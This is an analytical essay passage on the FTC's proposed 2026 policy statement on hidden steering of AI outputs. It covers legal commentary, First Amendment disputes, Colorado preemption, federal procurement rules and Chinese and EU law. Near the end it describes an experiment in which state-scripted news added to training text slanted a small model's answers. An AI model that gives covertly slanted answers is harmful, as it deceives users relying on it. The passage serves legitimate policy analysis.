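On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed applying this test to how developers design their models. It published the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in the Federal Register on 7 July, as 91 FR 41638, and took comments until the end of the month. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed it as a proposal. President Trump had ordered such a statement in December 2025, in Executive Order 14365, to deal with state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models".

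The FTC first argues that AI companies have told customers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. As evidence, it quotes marketing from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including the phrases "Meet your thinking partner" and "truth-seeking AI companion". It then says customers have learned to trust the systems with questions about health, money and relationships, citing the fact-checking figure that Anthropic's study doesn't really support. It infers that customers reasonably expect answers free of hidden aims.

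A company that steers its model toward some other aim without saying so would then break the promise. The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort its answer to a factual question to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Sayyed traces this example to a single Fox News story about an Anthropic employee's remarks. The altered minimum-wage figure is a similar case, in which a developer has its chatbot understate job losses to build support for raising the wage. The FTC does not accept the company's reason as a defence, whether it is public pressure, employees' political agendas or the wish to comply with state law.

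In the FTC's view, a developer doesn't breach Section 5 through honest error, such as when its model invents a study because of the limits of the technology, although a company could still mislead customers about how often this happens. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the policy's target as "intentional, design-based steering". The FTC also accepts that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once and that customers often expect this. In a footnote, it exempts limits that developers impose for cybersecurity and refusals to produce material that the First Amendment doesn't protect.

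A company can avoid liability by telling customers what its model is designed to favour. The notice must be clear and conspicuous, and persistent and prominent enough to change what customers expect. A sentence "buried in terms of service" would not be enough, and Arnold & Porter explain that a single notice would also fall short if later advertising drowned it out. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the FTC gives relatively little guidance on what would be enough. For example, a developer that has its chatbot survey both sides of the minimum-wage debate can't tell from the proposal whether a published specification would be sufficient or whether every answer needs a notice.

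Even a final statement would only announce how the FTC plans to use existing law, and would not itself be binding. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges interpret such laws without deferring to the agency. Sayyed argues that the FTC must go through formal rulemaking, with hearings and a record of evidence, to impose binding duties on the whole industry. The statement could still influence companies that want to avoid an investigation. Arnold & Porter warn that any perceived bias could prompt an inquiry, and that a business that fine-tunes another company's model could be at risk even though it has little control over how that model behaves.

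### What supporters and critics agree on

Many commenters who criticise the proposal accept part of it. Sayyed agrees with the FTC about motive, hidden disclaimers and honest error, and thinks people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when its designers had other aims. ACT, a trade association for app developers, supports enforcement against a company that says its system faithfully pursues a stated objective but knowingly sells something materially different. FDD, a national security think tank, also treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), but considers the proposal's focus too narrow. ICLE agrees that the FTC Act generally covers AI companies and favours national rules over differing state ones.

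There is also wide agreement about hidden advertising. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) rejects most of the FTC's theory on free-speech grounds, but accepts that a chatbot may deceive a user who asks for product advice if a hidden financial interest determines the answer. The FTC has treated search engines this way for years. It is less clear whether the same rule covers a restaurant owners' association that pays a developer to emphasise job losses, since the answer promotes a policy and not a product. The FTC would have a better case if the developer had also promised, as OpenAI has, that advertisers don't influence its answers.

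### Free speech and editorial judgment

Most of the legal dispute concerns the First Amendment, and critics rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case. Texas and Florida had restricted how social media platforms could moderate posts, and Texas defended its law partly by arguing that the platforms' feeds were skewed against conservatives. The Court treated choosing and arranging posts in a main feed as expression. It wrote that it is not the government's job to decide "what counts as the right balance" among private speakers' opinions.

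Szóka and colleagues think the same reasoning prevents the FTC from deciding when a chatbot is biased. ICLE extends its comparison with search engines to the law and argues that AI companies make editorial judgments when they choose training text and set policies for answers. In *Zhang v. Baidu*, a federal court in New York held that a Chinese search engine accused of leaving out pro-democracy material had exercised editorial discretion. The First Amendment also protects users' right to receive speech. The ACLU (2026) points out that people also use AI to express themselves, including in art and satire.

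The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether any of this applies to AI. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett left open whether a person with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform relies on a language model to remove posts. A developer that writes detailed rules for political answers looks more like an editor than a developer whose model picked up a slant nobody chose. This is a problem for the FTC because its theory applies only to deliberate steering, which is also the kind most likely to count as editorial judgment.

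Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, not the answers themselves. The First Amendment protects advertising less than other speech and doesn't protect fraud. Szóka and colleagues respond that the FTC can't decide whether a claim of accuracy is false without deciding what is accurate. They note that in 2004 activists asked the FTC to investigate Fox News for using the slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, declined because nobody could evaluate the complaint without evaluating the news.

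Another case they discuss suggests a compromise. Agora Financial sold a book containing a programme for people with type 2 diabetes. In 2020 a federal court declined to judge the book's medical theories, but it allowed the FTC to challenge two advertising claims. The advertising said the programme had nothing to do with changing your diet, when part of it was entirely about diet. It also said scientists had proven that the programme could reverse diabetes in 28 days, when there was no evidence that anyone had tested this. The court could reject both claims without deciding which theory of diabetes was right.

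A court could check some claims about chatbots in the same way. If a developer says it has never instructed its chatbot to take a side on the minimum wage, the court could check the system prompt and the guidance for raters without judging minimum wage policy. Sayyed recommends limiting the proposal to claims of this kind, such as whether a system consulted the sources the company named. This seems the most defensible version of the FTC's theory, but it would leave out most of the marketing that the FTC quotes. "Truth-seeking" is hard to measure, and in 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a similar complaint that YouTube had broken its lofty promises about free expression, which the court considered opinion or puffery.

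The critics also disagree with each other about motive. Sayyed says it is settled law that a company's reason for deceiving people is irrelevant. Szóka and colleagues reply that without an economic motive the speech isn't commercial, so the FTC has no authority over it. But a developer may slant its answers for political reasons and still advertise them as neutral to sell subscriptions, in which case the advertisement has an economic motive even if the slant does not.

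The proposal's examples make it more vulnerable in court. They concern "equity", "left-wing ideology" and efforts to avoid discrimination, and none describes a company that steers its model to the right. Sayyed also points out that an undisclosed safety refusal, in the same formal sense as an undisclosed political aim, leads users away from what they asked for. Customers may well expect safety refusals and not political steering, but Sayyed wants the FTC to produce evidence of this. Otherwise, a judge could conclude that the FTC is using consumer law to control which opinions chatbots express. The Cato Institute sees a pattern, because the FTC warned Apple News in February 2026 that its selection of news might also deceive users.

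A disclosure notice required by the government is compelled speech, so the First Amendment still applies. The Supreme Court allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about products. Szóka and colleagues doubt that any statement about a chatbot's political bias could be uncontroversial. Sayyed thinks a notice would be acceptable if it only had to describe what the system is designed to do. A notice that reads "This chatbot is instructed to give arguments against raising the minimum wage" would probably qualify, but "This chatbot puts ideology ahead of accuracy" would not, because it forces the company to repeat the government's opinion of its work.

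### Vague terms and missing evidence

The FTC concedes in a footnote that the exact line between bias and acceptable output "may be difficult to draw". It adds only that putting a single ideological objective above everything else counts as bias, which few developers do. A company that had its chatbot mention Dube's research slightly more often than Neumark's could not tell from the footnote whether it had broken the law.

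"Accuracy" also has more than one meaning. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) argues that for a language model, accuracy means fidelity to its training text, not to the world. This is true of a base model's predictions, but it's a poor guide to what customers want. Someone who asks for the federal minimum wage wants the real figure, even if most of the training text is out of date. Sayyed has a better objection, which is that accuracy is a meaningful standard for factual questions, but the FTC can't establish as fact what the best advice about a marriage or the best persuasive essay would be. Nor can it establish as fact whether the minimum wage should rise.

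A figure for how often people check facts shows at most how much they rely on chatbots, not what they believe about them. Szóka and colleagues suggest that people who don't check may just be busy or lazy. Sayyed adds that people could rely on a chatbot while expecting it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) complains that the FTC hasn't identified one false advertisement or one deceived consumer. Its title refers to 1978, when *The Washington Post* mocked the FTC as a "great national nanny" for proposing to limit television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. Congress then reduced the agency's powers.

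ICLE looked at what the companies tell customers and found warnings rather than promises. OpenAI writes that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek and Grok warn that outputs may be inaccurate. These warnings are weaker evidence than ICLE suggests, because customers can't learn from a warning about mistakes whether a developer slants the answers on purpose.

The FTC must also show materiality. It presumes that express claims matter to customers, but its 1983 policy calls for special caution with some implied claims. Sayyed thinks the FTC may be able to prove materiality, since people could plausibly care whether a system is answering their question or promoting something else. An experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr offers some support, since revealing a chatbot's hidden instructions roughly halved its effect on people's views. The experiment involved a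 campaign's chatbot, not the choice of a product, but it suggests that people respond differently once they know the chatbot's aim.

Szóka and colleagues, like ICLE, would leave the problem to competition, since customers can compare chatbots. Under its policy, the FTC will look closely before bringing a case about products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because companies that deceive repeat customers tend to lose them. Chatbots are cheap and people use them often, but a slanted answer can be very hard to evaluate. Sayyed acknowledges that ease of evaluation varies, and that alternatives don't help customers who can't detect the practice they might want to avoid.

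### Does correcting discrimination make a model less accurate?

The FTC worries that companies will sacrifice accuracy to avoid discriminating against particular groups. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, answers that correcting for bias makes AI systems more accurate. These systems learn from historical data, and where that data reflects discrimination or represents some people poorly, an uncorrected model will repeat the errors.

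Suppose a bank's loan officers used to reject many women who would have repaid. A model that learns to imitate their decisions will underrate women as borrowers, and correcting it will make its predictions more accurate. An uncorrected model is therefore not always the more accurate one. But some corrections reduce accuracy. If two groups repay at different rates, forcing the model to approve both equally often can make its predictions worse, which is one of the conflicts between fairness measures. Google's adjustment to Gemini also produced historical pictures that were plainly wrong. Whether a correction helps depends on what was wrong with the data, so neither the FTC nor the Center can decide the question with a general rule.

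The Center also notes that the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act encourage lenders to test their own systems for discrimination, and argues that a company that finds and fixes a problem might now worry that the fix counts as undisclosed steering. In a poll for the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, 75 percent of people supported making companies prove that the AI they use for housing, loan and job decisions doesn't discriminate. An advocacy group commissioned the poll, and support for a law isn't the same as an expectation about existing products. Still, the result is some evidence against assuming that customers would feel deceived by these corrections. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations have also asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

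### Can the FTC override Colorado's law?

*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado has repealed and replaced its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act, which was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The FTC objects to both versions. It says the original imposed a broad duty to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impacts (worse results for some groups, even without intent to discriminate), including impacts from a customer's foreseeable use of the output. It worries that the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, may still make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers.

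The FTC then argues that a company facing this kind of liability may alter its model's outputs without disclosing it, which would deceive customers and violate Section 5. Because federal law prevails over conflicting state law, the FTC concludes that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers has no force. In its press release, the FTC (2026) wrote that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies" into advancing the state's ideological objectives.

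The last step is sound, but it's hard to find a law it applies to. The National Consumer Law Center says the FTC hasn't identified any state law that requires companies to deceive anyone, and EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) denies that state AI laws require ideological bias at all. Sayyed argues that, under the proposal itself, a company could comply with both laws by adjusting a hiring tool to satisfy Colorado and telling its customers that it had done so. Steptoe, which doesn't oppose the proposal, describes the same solution.

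A state law can also be invalid if it obstructs what Congress wanted, even when companies can obey both state and federal law. Arnold & Porter think the FTC might argue that Colorado's law makes hidden distortion more likely by pushing developers to make changes that are hard to explain fully to customers. This is the FTC's better argument, but it depends on counting inconvenience as a conflict. TechFreedom (2026) had pointed out in March that Section 5 doesn't, by its terms, override any state law, and courts have long let states regulate deceptive practices alongside the FTC. A court would also give little weight to the FTC's opinion on whether federal law overrides Colorado's. Sayyed adds that if Colorado were really dictating what chatbots may express, a company could challenge the law under the First Amendment.

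### What the government will buy

The US government has more freedom when it is the customer. In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order singles out one side's ideas in describing neutrality, because it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma.

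The second principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. An official at the Department of Labor could ask for a speech in favour of a $25 minimum wage and get one. A developer could also have its model favour an increase unprompted, provided that officials could easily learn of this. The order lets companies meet the transparency requirement by sharing system prompts, specifications or test results, and tells the government to avoid demanding a model's weights where it can. This standard is easier to meet than the FTC's, which would require a prominent notice that ordinary customers are likely to see. The difference is reasonable because a government buyer has staff who can read a specification before signing a contract.

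In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-26-04, which told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and must write the two principles into contracts for language models. They must also obtain from the seller a way for users to report outputs that break the principles, along with basic documents that include its acceptable-use policy and a description of the model. A company that violates the terms can lose the contract.

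In June 2026, the government proposed a standard contract clause based on the same principles. Szóka and colleagues quote its central passage, which requires contractors not to "intentionally introduce or embed partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs. The passage doesn't repeat the exception for judgments that users request or can readily discover. If the final clause has no such exception, a contractor might have to refuse a request for a partisan speech, or at least worry about fulfilling one.

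These rules could also affect the models the public gets, because selling everyone the same model would be cheaper for a developer than building a separate one for the government. Szóka and colleagues also warn the FTC against using neutrality promises that companies make to win federal contracts as evidence of deception. The usual reason to presume that an advertiser's claim matters to customers is that the advertiser chose to make it, but here the government would have required it.

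### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

State officials can bring deception cases too. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about their chatbots' responses to a request to rank the five most recent presidents by their record on antisemitism. Bailey complained that the chatbots had put Donald Trump last, though Microsoft's had declined to produce a ranking. He called the answers misleading, suggested that the companies might have broken Missouri's consumer protection law, and demanded internal documents about how they select or suppress material to shape their chatbots' answers.

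The inquiry shows how easily a theory about accuracy can become a dispute about opinions. Bailey treated last place as a false statement, which assumes that there is a correct order. He could have complained about a specific factual error in a chatbot's account of a president's record. But a ranking also depends on how much weight to give a speech, an appointment or a decision about Israel, and no evidence determines those weights. His request for documents was closer to something a court could use. If a company had advertised that it never adjusts political answers, and its files contained an instruction to put Trump last, it would have made a false claim about its product regardless of how the presidents should be ranked.

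### China and the European Union

China's interim rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" rather than to be neutral, and ban content that incites people to subvert state power or undermine national unity. The rules also require developers to improve the accuracy of what their models generate, but where the two requirements conflict, a developer has an obvious reason to put the political one first. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to compile one bank of questions that a model should refuse and another of questions that it should answer. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second, so a developer can't comply by making the model refuse every question about politics.

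Researchers have found differences consistent with these rules. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and contained more errors. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The Center belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, but its result is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

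Developers following the rules may not account for all of the difference. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say by shaping the web* describes an experiment in which researchers added news articles scripted by the Chinese state to the training text of a small open model. The model then gave more favourable answers than the unmodified version nearly 80 percent of the time. Other Chinese media had a weaker effect. A developer in California that collects text from the web could therefore pass on some of Beijing's slant without knowing it. The FTC's theory of deliberate steering wouldn't cover this, because nobody at the company would have chosen the slant.

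The European Union requires neither official values nor neutrality. Its AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that manipulated someone in financial distress into taking a ruinous loan might meet that standard. A chatbot that quietly left out Dube's research on the minimum wage probably wouldn't, because it is hard to show that one slanted answer significantly harmed the reader. The Act's labelling rule for AI systems doesn't require companies to disclose a slant either.

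Europe's older consumer law is closer to the FTC's test. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading claims and omissions that are likely to change an average consumer's decision about a product. A developer that sold subscriptions to a "neutral" chatbot and secretly slanted its answers could break this law without meeting the AI Act's standard for manipulation. An amendment also bans search services from hiding that a company has paid for a result or a higher ranking. The amendment was written with lists of products and websites in mind, so a court would still have to decide whether it covers a chatbot that recommends one sponsored flight within a paragraph.
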